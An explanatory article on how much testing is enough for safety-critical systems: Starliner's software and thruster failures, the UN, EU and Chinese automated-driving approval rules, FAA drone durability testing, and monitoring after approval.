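A new spacecraft may make only one or two test flights before it carries people, so nearly all the evidence for its safety has to be gathered on the ground. Boeing built its Starliner capsule to take astronauts to the International Space Station under a contract with NASA. The capsule's first orbital flight had no crew and depended on its own software. Boeing had tested that software on one part of the mission at a time, never on the whole mission from beginning to end. The flight exposed one fault that these tests had missed, and engineers found another while the capsule was in orbit.

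### A clock 11 hours out

Starliner lifted off on an Atlas V rocket on 20 December 2019. After separation, it was supposed to fire its engines 31 minutes into the flight to reach a stable orbit. The software scheduled such manoeuvres with a mission timer, which it set from the rocket's clock. NASA explained that the rocket sets the correct launch time only in the last phase of the countdown, and that a coding error made Starliner read the time before then. Burghardt (2020), in *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation*, reports that Starliner read the clock about 11 hours before launch. When the burn was due, the timer would therefore have shown roughly eleven and a half hours instead of 31 minutes. The software treated the burn as long past and skipped it.

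Controllers in Houston tried to command the burn by radio, but interference disrupted the link. They got the capsule into a stable orbit, but by then it had used too much fuel to reach the station.

The timer fault led engineers to recheck the software for the rest of the flight, and they found a second fault. The crew capsule separates from the service module before re-entry. A controller in the service module then fires its thrusters to move it out of the way, using a table of thrusters and valves called a jet map. Starliner needs one jet map for the joined spacecraft and another for the service module alone, but Boeing had loaded only the first. According to Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems*, the service module could have hit the capsule and damaged its heat shield. Boeing sent a correction in time, and the capsule landed safely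 in New Mexico on 22 December. If the timer had worked, the engineers would have had no particular reason to look for the second fault.

### How each part could pass

Boeing and United Launch Alliance, which builds the Atlas V, simulated the launch together, ending the simulation when the capsule separated from the rocket. The capsule makes its first timer-controlled manoeuvres after separation, so a wrong time had no visible effect and the test passed.

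Other tests covered later parts of the mission, and each had to start from an assumed state, including position, fuel level and time. If the testers entered the correct time at the start of the orbital test, that test would pass as well, because the software for the burn worked. The fault was in a value that the first part of the mission passed to the second, and no test covered both parts.

Passing separate tests of two parts of a mission is evidence that the combined mission will work only if the first part ends in a state from which the testers tried the second. They can check this without a long run by comparing the values, including the clock, at the end of one test with those at the start of the next. John Mulholland, Boeing's programme manager, said the team hadn't recognised how much depended on the clock.

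More testing of the separate parts does little about such faults. Suppose a mission has ten parts, each with a 99% chance of being free of faults, and nine joins between them, each with a 95% chance. If these chances are independent, the whole mission is free of faults with probability

0.99¹⁰ × 0.95⁹ ≈ 57%.

Testing each part until it has a 99.9% chance of working raises the whole system's chance only to 62%. Raising each join to 99% instead, with the parts unchanged, gives 83%.

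Boeing missed the jet-map fault for a different reason. It tested the separation software with an emulator, which simulated the propulsion controller, because the real controller was in New Mexico for test firings of the service module. The emulator did not have the correct jet map either, so the test could not reveal the mistake. By the time of the flight, the controller was back in the laboratory. Engineers ran the separation sequence with it while Starliner was in orbit and found the fault, so this hardware-in-the-loop test took less than the two days of the mission.

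That is stronger evidence than Boeing has for the timer. Mulholland said a longer simulation would have caught the fault, but he made that judgement afterwards. It is still very plausible, because the joint simulation only had to continue to the first burn, and a timer set at the wrong moment fails every time, unlike a flaky test.

### Twenty-five hours against $410 million

Mulholland said a single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours. He denied that the team had taken shortcuts, and Space Daily's *Boeing says longer Starliner software tests could have prevented flight failure* quotes him as saying the decision was "definitely not a matter of cost". The engineers thought it more logical to test the mission in pieces.

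Testing a mission in separate parts saves time mainly on repeats. If something goes wrong in hour 20 of a continuous run, the engineers may have to repeat the first 19 hours to test the repair. With separate tests, they can repeat only the part that failed, and several teams can work at once. But if the separate tests cover the whole mission, they take about as many hours in total as one continuous run.

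A month after the flight, Boeing (2020) reported a pretax charge of $410 million, mainly to set aside money in case NASA required another uncrewed mission. That is roughly what repeating the flight would cost, excluding the cost to NASA of waiting for a second American spacecraft.

The cost of the omitted run is not public, but it would have to be very high to change the comparison. At $100,000 an hour, a deliberately high guess, a 25-hour run would cost $2.5 million. A developer who expects to lose $410 million if the flight fails should pay for that run if it has at least a 1 in 164 chance of preventing the failure. Repeating the run after each of 20 software changes would cost $50 million, about an eighth of the charge.

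However, a run from launch to docking would not have caught both faults, because the separation comes after undocking. Even a run to landing would have missed the separation fault if it had used the same emulator. Starliner took the wrong time about 11 hours before launch, so a simulation that began at lift-off with the correct time already entered would have missed the timing error.

Overlapping tests might have been a good compromise. If Boeing had divided the 25 hours into five parts and continued each of the first four for an hour into the next, it would have added four hours of testing and covered every transition between parts. That would have exposed the missed burn, which was due soon after separation from the rocket. Overlapping tests would be less useful for problems that build up over many hours, such as falling fuel reserves or rising temperatures.

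### What the review recommended

A joint NASA-Boeing review team had identified 61 corrective actions by March 2020. GeekWire reports that the team also found 49 gaps in Boeing's software testing. In its summary, NASA called for better end-to-end tests and for emulators similar enough to the flight system to expose its faults.

The final list, in July 2020, had 80 recommendations. Twenty-one concerned testing and simulation, including more tests of hardware and software together. Engadget's *Probe of failed Boeing Starliner launch finds a long list of problems* highlights the call for an end-to-end test before each flight, using as much real flight hardware as possible. According to SpaceNews, Mulholland said Boeing would also specify which hardware had to be in the laboratory for each test, as well as which tests to run. This addresses the missing controller, since testers could no longer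 use an emulator just because the real component was elsewhere.

Boeing simulated the full mission in 2021, before the second uncrewed flight. According to SciTechDaily, the simulation began 26 hours before launch and continued through docking, 32 hours of preparations for undocking, and landing. The early start meant it included the period in which Starliner had read the wrong time. Operators in the NASA control rooms commanded the simulation using the actual flight procedures, so it also tested their work.

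Such a run is good at finding faults that appear every time. But it covers only one mission under one set of conditions, so a pass is much weaker evidence against faults that depend on an unusual combination of conditions. The full list of recommendations is not public, as New Atlas notes, so outsiders cannot check how many variations Boeing had to test.

### Heat that the ground tests left out

The second uncrewed flight reached the station in 2022, although three thrusters on the service module failed on the way. Starliner launched with astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams on 5 June 2024. As it approached the station, its flight computer shut down five of the service module's small thrusters after detecting abnormal pressure in their combustion chambers. The capsule temporarily lost full control of its movement. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters, and the capsule docked.

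In *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028*, Emily B (2026) describes two heat-related causes. Some of the liquid oxidizer, which the fuel needs to burn, turned to vapour before it reached the combustion chambers. Valve seals also swelled into the flow path, partly because a design and manufacturing defect left them poorly supported.

Ground tests before the flight had not reproduced these conditions. According to New Space Economy's summary of NASA's later investigation, testers had fired the thrusters alone, without the heat from the larger engines beside them. They had also cooled the thrusters between runs to start the next run sooner.

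A hypothetical thruster that warms by 40 degrees in each series of firings and cools by 10 degrees before the next would be 160 degrees above its starting temperature after five series in flight. If testers cooled it to its starting temperature before each series, it would never be more than 40 degrees above that temperature, even after all five series. Like the separate software tests, these thruster tests started from a state that the preceding part of a real mission would not have produced.

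With Starliner docked at the station, NASA and Boeing tried to recreate the problem at the White Sands Test Facility in New Mexico. They fired a new thruster in more than 1,000 pulses, copying the sequence from launch to docking, including the astronauts' manual flying. At first, the thruster didn't get as hot as the flight data suggested, even with added heaters, SpaceNews reported in July 2024. NASA suspected that the housings around the thrusters, called doghouses, held more heat than engineers had thought.

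The team then fired longer and more frequent pulses. Boeing's *Starliner thruster ground testing complete, data reviews underway* (2024) reports that this reproduced the loss of thrust. The result was good evidence that heat could cause the problem, but weaker evidence about how the thrusters would perform on the return flight, because the team had changed the firing pattern to make up for heat that the test stand did not supply.

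NASA brought Starliner back empty in September 2024, and its astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March. Starliner landed safely, but a thruster on the crew module failed during the descent. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes the investigators' finding that losing another thruster that controlled the same direction would have killed any crew aboard.

### Warnings that did not stop the flight

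NASA's investigation, published in February 2026, found that missing tests were only part of the problem. Tests before the 2019 flight had already shown that the thrusters could exceed the temperatures Boeing had qualified them for, but NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the issue.

Thrusters had also failed on both uncrewed flights. According to New Space Economy's summary, the capsule recorded chamber pressure too slowly to capture thruster pulses as short as five milliseconds, and engineers mistook early thruster failures for faulty sensors. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that some earlier investigations had reached the wrong diagnosis and others had accepted a problem as unexplained, according to Aerospace America. More tests would not have helped much if engineers had explained away the results in the same way.

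The investigators identified three root causes, all organisational: NASA's hands-off approach to the contract, inadequate systems engineering at Boeing, and NASA's strong wish to have two companies that could carry astronauts. Such causes can also lead to gaps in testing. Behind the Black, an opinion blog, quotes a passage in which the investigators link the hands-off approach to gaps in end-to-end verification and interface management. The schedule probably made matters worse. For 41 months of a five-year period before the crewed flight, a planned launch date was within six months, so there was rarely an obvious time to begin a long series of new tests.

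NASA also did not use its contractual right to see data from Boeing's flight simulator, and so never fully analysed failures that had occurred there, according to its inspector general's report, *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*.

Starliner's total costs therefore don't show how much skipping integrated tests cost. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) puts the programme's extra costs at more than $2 billion, most of which Boeing paid, and the cost to the government of the 2024 problems at about $200 million. Those figures include the costs of design defects, delays and management failures. The $410 million charge is much easier to connect with the omitted software test.

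Hindsight also makes the missing test look more obvious than it was. Anyone who knows about the clock fault can design a test that catches it, but before the flight the clock was one value among many. Starliner is well documented because it failed. A programme that tested its software in pieces and then flew without trouble would not have led to a public investigation, so this one case can't show how often the practice causes a failure. SpaceX's capsule completed its first uncrewed flight to the station in March 2019, but the two flights are hard to compare, partly because NASA had watched SpaceX's software development more closely.

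### Testing the repair

Boeing has added heat barriers and parts that carry heat away from the thrusters, and has changed the software to fire the thrusters less often. Emily B reports that these changes lowered thruster temperatures by around 100°F (56°C) in ground tests. Because earlier ground tests had underestimated the heat, NASA plans to check the temperatures on another uncrewed flight, Starliner-1, in January 2027.

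One clean flight would rule out only failure rates above 95% per flight, by the formula for a run without failures. The temperature readings will be more informative, because engineers can compare them with the ground tests and with the temperature at which the oxidizer begins to vaporise. If the thrusters stay well below that temperature throughout the approach, the flight will be much stronger evidence that the repair works than a pass alone would be.

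However, the next crew will fly with different valves. Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026) reports that NASA and Boeing will finish redesigning the service module's thruster valves only after Starliner-1. Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026) gives a target of mid-2028 for the crewed mission that will use them. Under this plan, the new valves will first fly with astronauts aboard, so the evidence for their safety will have to come from ground tests that reproduce the full heat of a mission.

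## Approval rules: how UN Regulation No. 185 and the US drone rules judge a limited set of tests

NASA and Boeing could agree on how much testing one spacecraft needed. An authority that approves cars or drones needs a rule that works for many manufacturers, including some whose machines don't exist yet. UN Regulation No. 185, on automated driving, lets manufacturers choose their tests but requires them to justify the choice. For small drones, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has instead required flights with no serious failure.

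### A regulation without a fixed list of tests

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body where governments agree on common vehicle rules, voted for Regulation No. 185 on 24 June 2026 and adopted a companion text, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, at the same session. Both cover systems that do all the driving while they are switched on, including those that can ask a person to take over, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Driver assistance, where a person remains responsible throughout, falls under other rules.

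The UN vehicle rules come in two texts, Regulation No. 185 and a Global Technical Regulation (GTR), because they fall under two treaties. Regulation No. 185 belongs to the 1958 agreement, in which most countries recognise each other's type approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the others. The GTR belongs to the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China and covers technical rules but not mutual approvals. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to begin putting all or part of the GTR into its own law, or tell the forum why it can't.

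Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) called it a draft in a notice of 30 July, and it will count as adopted six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object.

An earlier rule shows what the new one leaves out. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, says when a car must avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in front of it. Provided that the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for long enough, the car has to avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

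v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second, 6 is a braking rate in metres per second squared, and 0.35 is a delay. If the car is 10 metres per second faster, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 12 metres. An assessor can stage that cut-in on a track and see whether the car passes.

Regulation No. 185 has few criteria of this kind. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum that the new texts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release than on strict test methods (*Automated Driving Systems*, 2026, from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues documents on vehicle rules). The car has to perform to the standard of a competent and careful human driver.

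This is a reasonable choice for machines that differ so much. A list of cut-ins suited to a motorway system would be little use for testing a delivery vehicle that drives on pavements, and developers can tune a car to a published list. But it leaves the manufacturer and its assessor to make the hardest decision, which is how many tests are enough.

### What goes into the safety case

The safety case has to connect each claim about the car to evidence through an argument. For example, a claim might be that the car handles a sudden cut-in anywhere in its operational design domain (ODD). The evidence would be the test results, and the argument would explain why the cut-ins tested represent the others. The manufacturer also has to maintain a safety management system, which is its set of procedures for finding hazards, controlling software changes and learning from incidents.

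Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the paragraphs of the regulation that matter most for a limited set of tests. Foretellix sells software for measuring test coverage, so it has an interest in a strict reading, but the quoted wording is clear enough. The manufacturer must describe how it identified scenarios for normal driving, for critical moments that call for prompt action to avoid a crash, and for failures of the system itself, such as a dead sensor. It must also explain how it selected tests to give "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and state the method, metrics and targets it used to decide what was reasonable.

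The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, which the regulation calls pillars. The assessor judges their combined coverage, so a manufacturer can leave a test out of one pillar if another covers it. For example, it can do thousands of simulations of a child running out from behind a parked van, stage the event a few times on a track with a dummy, and never try it on a public road.

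The regulation sets no figure for coverage, and the choice of metric can change the result greatly. The four tests in the earlier example cover every level of ten conditions but only 25% of the pairs of levels (180 of 720). A manufacturer could truthfully report either 100% or 25% coverage, and only the assessor's judgement would prevent an approval based on the higher figure.

The entry for one of these paragraphs in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal to limit that freedom. Assessors would check coverage of four things: the surroundings in which the car drove, the driving skills it showed, the types of scenario, and the traffic rules it had to obey. According to a footnote, none of the four can robustly document coverage on its own. A manufacturer with excellent coverage of weather could therefore still have to explain why it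 had never tested how the car responds to a stopped school bus.

Another Commission proposal from the same day, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, encourages manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios they chose and removes an earlier reference to statistical methods for setting the sample size. There is an argument for removing the reference, because such methods fit badly with scenarios that were not drawn at random. But a manufacturer can then justify 500 tests without saying what failure rate 500 passes would rule out.

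### Whether miles still count

Foretellix also writes that, under the regulation, "miles driven is not evidence". It cites no paragraph for this, and none of the paragraphs it quotes excludes mileage. They suggest that mileage can count as evidence, since real-world testing is one of the three pillars and every road test produces miles. UN News (2026) likewise lists real-world trials among the ways manufacturers must demonstrate their design.

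Total mileage doesn't show coverage, because cars can drive a million miles on dry motorways without being tested in snow. A manufacturer that submits only the total, without saying where and in what conditions the cars drove, has not met the requirement for metrics and targets.

Miles driven are still the best evidence of the average crash rate, as Waymo's record shows. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, asks in its comments on the draft GTR that manufacturers report miles driven with the system switched on, because crash counts mean little without them. Coverage and mileage are evidence of different things, so a manufacturer that has both should submit both.

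### Justifying a smaller test set

Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 scenarios for a motorway system and has simulated all of them successfully. Running them all on the track at Mcity's price of $146 each would cost $146,000. The manufacturer wants to run 200 there, for about $29,000, and rely on simulation for the other 800. The quoted paragraphs don't forbid this. The scope of BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, the British edition of an international standard, includes optimising prioritised sets of test cases, along with criteria such as how common and how critical a scenario is.

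The manufacturer first has to break the ODD down into conditions it can test. If the system is designed for speeds up to 130 km/h, in rain but not snow, with at least 100 metres of visibility, then each limit needs tests on both sides. At 90 metres of visibility, the car should detect that it is outside its ODD and hand over to the driver or stop safely. Reducing the test set can easily remove these tests, because a tool that selects typical scenarios will classify those near the limits as unusual.

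Next, the team should write down its rule for choosing the 200 scenarios before it sees any track results. Otherwise it could choose scenarios the car had already passed. The rule might require a covering array, in which every pair of conditions appears in at least one test, plus extra tests for sensor failures and for handing over to the driver. Both the 200 and the full 1,000 could then cover 100% of the pairs.

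Many reduction tools remove tests until coverage is about to fall, so matching the full set's coverage shows only that the tool worked as designed, not that the omitted tests would have passed. The method for choosing simulated roads left out 30% of the failing roads, although its groups were meant to represent every kind of bend.

Coverage measures assume that a car which completes a manoeuvre from one starting state would also complete it from every state it passed through on the way. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* tested eight open-source autopilots and found that most did not behave this consistently. If the manufacturer's car is like them, a pass at 100 km/h with a 40-metre gap may be weak evidence that it would pass at 95 km/h with a 38-metre gap. The team can check by repeating some of the 200 scenarios with small changes. If the results switch between pass and fail, its categories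 are too broad to support the reduction in tests.

As with the simulated roads, the manufacturer can defend omitting the 800 scenarios by running a random sample of them on the track. The key figure is how often a simulated pass becomes a physical failure, since the safety case relies on the passes. By the formula for a series of tests without failures, if 59 sampled scenarios all pass on the track, the manufacturer can say with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of the omitted scenarios would pass in simulation but fail on the track. With the 200 selected tests, that makes 259 runs at a cost of about $38,000, a quarter of the full price.

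However, 5% of 800 is 40 scenarios, which an assessor may find too many. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 random runs, which brings the total to 500 and reduces the saving from three quarters to half. Rare conditions such as fog still need separate tests.

| What the regulation asks for | What a manufacturer needs for a smaller set |
|---|---|
| A method for identifying scenarios | The full list from which it removed tests, including failures of the system |
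| Reasons for the selection | A rule written before the results, with the omitted tests on record |
| Coverage metrics and targets | Figures for combinations as well as single conditions, and for the limits of the ODD |
| Combined coverage of the three pillars | Evidence that simulated passes hold on the track |
| Tests suited to the claim | A random check of the omitted tests on the version to be released |

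The right-hand column is an interpretation. The regulation doesn't mention random checks or records of omitted tests, and an assessor might accept less. But without those checks and records, the argument for leaving tests out depends on the same ideas about which tests are similar that the tool used to remove them.

### How the assessor checks the evidence

An approval authority, or a technical service working for it, examines the safety case and then runs confirmatory tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft GTR, says authorities could also demand demonstrations, audits or more testing.

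Discussions in April 2026 covered how far an assessor may go beyond the manufacturer's own list. SAE, the engineering organisation that defined the levels of driving automation, proposed that the assessor could name situations missing from the evidence and request tests of them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The assessor and manufacturer would agree on how to run those tests. This may be the most valuable check on a reduced test set, because the assessor doesn't share the manufacturer's ideas about which situations are alike.

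Confirmatory tests have a more modest purpose, which another SAE proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, describes as verifying that the manufacturer's own testing is accurate. A small number of tests can do that only roughly. If 5% of the manufacturer's reported passes were wrong, 20 tests picked at random would have a 64% chance of exposing at least one. If 1% were wrong, the chance would be 18%. Twenty tests can expose careless or dishonest reporting, but they add very little to what the manufacturer's own thousands of tests show about rare failures.

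The assessor can do better by choosing tests deliberately, which the Commission's proposed explanation allows. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the assessor may use the system description and the claims in the safety case to pick scenarios inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. If the manufacturer claims that its car copes with low sun on a wet road, the assessor can test that claim directly.

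The same proposal allows virtual confirmatory tests, within the limits of the simulator. They are cheap and can show that the manufacturer reported its simulations correctly. But if the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, any error in its model of fog or braking will appear in both sets of results, as happened when the jet map in Boeing's emulator did not match the spacecraft's. At least some of the confirmatory tests should therefore be physical.

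Under a proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the manufacturer repeats any confirmatory test that seems to show that the car breaks the rules. If the result is the same, the manufacturer develops a remedy and submits evidence that it works. If the result differs, the two sides discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do. This is fair to a manufacturer whose car failed because a dummy was badly placed. But a car with an intermittent fault may pass a single repeat by luck, so the two sides would need to agree on the number of repeats before running the test again.

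Much depends on the assessor's competence. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements also applied to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. The British representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants it. That makes sense under mutual recognition, but it means a country may have to accept a coverage target its own experts never examined. If authorities differ in strictness, manufacturers have a reason to apply to the most lenient one.

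In September the United Kingdom pointed out that some of the regulation's requirements have no matching assessment and some assessments have no matching requirement, according to a list of documents on GlobalAutoRegs. Guidance on applying the regulation went to the World Forum's November session, also according to GlobalAutoRegs, and a new workshop on putting the rules into practice first met in October. The meaning of "reasonable coverage" will probably depend as much on the first approvals as on the regulation's text.

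In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars without needing approval before sale, and NHTSA steps in afterwards if it finds a defect. Consumer Reports warns that a safety case could become a documentation exercise under this system, because the company alone would decide whether its car is safe enough. It wants NHTSA to review safety cases itself or require an independent expert to do so. The criticism is strong because the UN approach has few fixed tests, so without independent review, monitoring after release would be almost the only check left.

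### When a simulator counts as evidence

Since the manufacturer can replace most physical tests with simulated ones, the regulation requires it to show that its simulator is credible. Sidley notes that the simulator's users must understand its limitations as well as its results.

The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426, which has governed approvals of fully automated vehicles in Europe since 2022, bases a simulator's credibility on five properties: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces physical data, whether its calculations are correct, what training its users need, and whether it suits the purpose. A good score on one doesn't make up for a bad score on another; for example, an accurate tyre model can't support a claim about cameras.

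A team that wants to simulate braking on a wet motorway might first check the calculations, for example by halving the time step and making sure that the stopping distance hardly changes. Then it varies each input to see which ones matter, and finds, say, that friction matters most. Next it compares simulated stops with physical ones, using track runs that it didn't use to adjust the model. Finally it states the range of speeds and surfaces for which the comparison holds.

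That last step is the one that a team in a hurry is most likely to neglect. Suppose the simulator assumes a friction of 0.50 and the real road has 0.45. The braking distance is

v² / (2 × friction × 9.81),

so at 50 km/h the simulated car stops in 19.7 metres and the real one in 21.9. A difference of about two metres may look acceptable. At 130 km/h, the same error in friction makes the distances 133 and 148 metres, and the car that stopped just in time in the simulator hits the obstacle. A team that checked its model only at low speed, where track tests are cheap and safe, has no evidence for the speeds at which it most wants to avoid physical tests.

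The validation report also needs to state separately how often physical tests confirmed the simulator's passes, because average agreement doesn't show whether those passes are reliable. The rover's simulator predicted failures well, but the physical rover failed nearly half of the tests it had passed in simulation.

The International Organization for Standardization also addresses simulator credibility in ISO/PAS 34506:2026, a publicly available specification. This type of document needs less agreement than a full standard and lets industry start using a method while experts still debate it. At a May 2026 workshop on extending the virtual-testing provisions for automated driving to other vehicle rules, participants still had to agree on basic points such as how to treat uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*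 (2026).

Showing that a simulator is credible also costs money. Its fog model needs measurements in real fog before anyone can trust it, and a simulator validated for one camera may need new measurements for the next. A manufacturer that skips 800 track runs therefore has to spend part of the saving on showing that the runs were unnecessary. The investment pays off if the company reuses the simulator for many software releases, but much less if the simulator serves only a single small fleet.

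### Europe's numbers and China's standard

The EU regulation is more specific than the UN's. It describes tests for the authority to run, such as lane changes, cut-ins and braking for a stationary obstacle. It also gives an indicative target for the overall risk of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation when a system comes on the market. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk.

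Demonstrating that number by driving would take 30 million hours without a death, or more than three and a half years for a fleet that drives as much as Waymo's. The number is still useful as a target for the safety case. A manufacturer can estimate how often its cars will meet each type of danger, how often they will fail to handle it and how often a failure will kill someone, then add up the resulting death rates and compare the total with the target. An assessor can dispute each of these estimates more easily than a general claim that the car is as good as a careful driver.

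The European Commission (2025) and its science service, the Joint Research Centre, have each published guidance that helps with interpretation. The Commission's guidance covers the type-approval requirements, and the Centre's has one appendix on generating scenarios and another on safety targets.

In 2026 the European Commission amended the EU regulation so that manufacturers can get approval for unlimited numbers of cars with automated valet parking, where the car finds its own space at very low speed. The Commission accepts safety validation through selected scenarios for this use. A small test set is sensible here because a car park has a limited layout and few kinds of road user, and a car moving at walking pace can stop in a metre or two. The omitted scenarios are therefore less varied than on a motorway, and a missed failure does less harm. The amendment also brings some definitions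 closer to the UN's.

China published its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. China's representative had told the UN drafting group in January that the national rules build on the GTR and add more detailed provisions. A manufacturer's argument that satisfied a European assessor may therefore need additional evidence in China.

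### Failure-free hours for a delivery drone

The Matternet M2 is a four-rotor drone that carries small packages such as medical samples. In September 2022 it became the first delivery drone to receive a standard type certificate from the FAA. Rules written for passenger aircraft require a detailed analysis of each component, which is poorly suited to a small, inexpensive drone built mostly from off-the-shelf parts. The FAA therefore used durability and reliability testing, which checks whether the drone keeps flying, largely without analyzing its individual components.

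Its airworthiness criteria for the M2 require the drone to complete the test flights without a loss of flight, a loss of control, an excursion outside its permitted area, or an emergency landing outside the operator's designated recovery areas. Once a drone has started the tests, the manufacturer has to report every flight the drone makes. Otherwise, a company could discard bad results by blaming the set-up.

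The FAA agrees on the number of hours with each applicant instead of fixing it in the criteria, and it asks for more when the drone will fly over more people. If the earlier formula is applied to hours instead of trials, 3,000 hours without a failure rule out failure rates above about one in 1,000 hours. Twenty drones flying eight hours a day could complete such a test in under three weeks. The method works for small drones because they are cheap enough to test this way, but not for cars, because their acceptable failure rates are thousands of times lower.

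To be likely to pass, a drone has to be much more reliable than the test can prove. A drone that fails once in 1,000 hours has only a 5% chance of flying 3,000 hours without a failure. At one failure in 10,000 hours the chance is 74%, and for a 95% chance the drone has to fail less than once in about 58,000 hours. A fairly good design can therefore fail by bad luck, which usually means changing the drone and flying a new series of tests.

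The flight hours must also include the most adverse combinations of the conditions listed in the criteria: the distance and duration of flights, the complexity of the route, weight and balance, air density, temperature, airspeed, wind, weather, night flying if the applicant asks for it, battery capacity and the number of drones per pilot. The mix of routes must represent the planned operation. In separate tests of likely breakdowns, such as the loss of a motor, the radio link or satellite navigation, the drone must stay under control and inside its area.

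This is stricter than a simple total of hours, but it can't provide enough test time in each condition. If strong wind at full weight makes up 1% of a 3,000-hour test, the drone flies 30 hours in it. Thirty hours without a failure rule out only failure rates above one per ten hours for that combination, whatever the overall rate. The certificate partly addresses this by limiting where and how the drone may fly, so an operator can't fly it in a storm if it was tested only in mild weather.

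The drone method leaves the applicant less room for argument than Regulation No. 185 does, because anyone can check whether a drone crashed, while competent assessors may disagree about whether test coverage was reasonable. The drone method also depends less on a simulator. But it proves only a fairly modest level of reliability, and if the flight software changes, it is unclear, as with cars, whether the hours flown before the change still count.

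The FAA has since proposed a different scheme in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (August 2025). Under this rule, most drones that fly beyond their pilot's sight would not need a type certificate. The manufacturer would instead test the drone against FAA-accepted industry standards and declare that it complies. This would make approval faster and cheaper, but it would also bring drone approval closer to the American system for cars, in which companies certify their own products. The strength of the declaration as evidence of safety would depend on the flight tests in the standards and on how often the FAA checked the records.

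### Monitoring after approval

Eriksson argued in November 2026 that approval leaves the uncertainty about automated cars unresolved and extends the experiment to public roads. The first claim is true, because a certificate records that an authority found the safety argument good enough but doesn't reduce the remaining risk.

Regulators come close to admitting that tests don't settle whether automated cars are safe. Regulation No. 185 requires manufacturers to keep monitoring their cars and reporting on them, so that authorities can assess their performance in real traffic, UN News reports. The cars must also record safety-related data. There would be less need for these requirements if the tests had settled the question. The FIA, a federation of motoring clubs that also governs motor racing, welcomed the regulations but said in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*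 (2026) that they are not "the definitive validation of this technology".

Regulators argue that some failures can be found only by driving in traffic, and that delaying the cars also does harm if they are safer than human drivers. Waymo's record supports both points. Its cars' problem with school buses was discovered only in traffic, and they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Whether such an experiment is responsible or reckless depends on how much harm a hidden fault can do before someone notices and repairs it.

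That depends on the size of the fleet. Suppose a fault causes one dangerous incident per 10 million miles. If 1,000 cars each drive 200 miles a week with the system on, the first incident will happen after about a year on average. With 100,000 cars, there will be about two incidents a week. Finding and repairing the fault might take eight weeks, roughly the time between the first school-bus citation that Waymo listed and the end of its software update. In those eight weeks, the large fleet will have about 16 more incidents, while the small one will probably have none.

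A small fleet therefore puts the public at less risk than a large one but provides evidence more slowly. The obvious compromise is to enlarge the fleet in steps, with a limit on failures at each step. Neither the coverage paragraphs of Regulation No. 185 nor its reporting duties set such steps. An authority that accepts a reduced test set could reasonably ask for them, since evidence from the road would then gradually make up for the tests the manufacturer left out.

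Consumer Reports describes rapid notification of critical events, short-term reports on other serious ones, and periodic reports on trends. It also wants each report to record whether the car was outside its operational design domain (ODD), whether part of the system had failed and whether someone was assisting remotely. An assessor could use those details to find out which part of the safety case was wrong. For example, a crash in fog that the car should have recognised as outside its domain points to a missing boundary test.

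Crashes alone are slow to reveal safety problems, so the European Commission has studied measures that give earlier warning. It tested several on SHRP2, a large American collection of recorded everyday driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a presentation summarised on GlobalAutoRegs. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and the time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that a randomly chosen crash would rate as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time.

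That is good enough to watch for a change after a software update, because short gaps are far more common than crashes. But it can't reliably identify individual dangers, because crashes are so rare compared with normal driving that most alarms would be false. The recordings also come from human drivers, and an automated car may get into trouble in ways unrelated to following too closely.

Two further proposals could affect how much regulators have to rely on monitoring. Japan wants to examine cars in which a single neural network handles everything from perception to steering. Outsiders can't easily explain or reproduce such a car's decisions, so they may not be able to tell whether an incident was an isolated fault or a sign of many others. The Netherlands has proposed an AI management system that would control changes through a company's procedures instead of requiring new approval for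 each updated model. Frequent updates would then reach the road sooner, and the manufacturer's own regression tests would be the main check before release.
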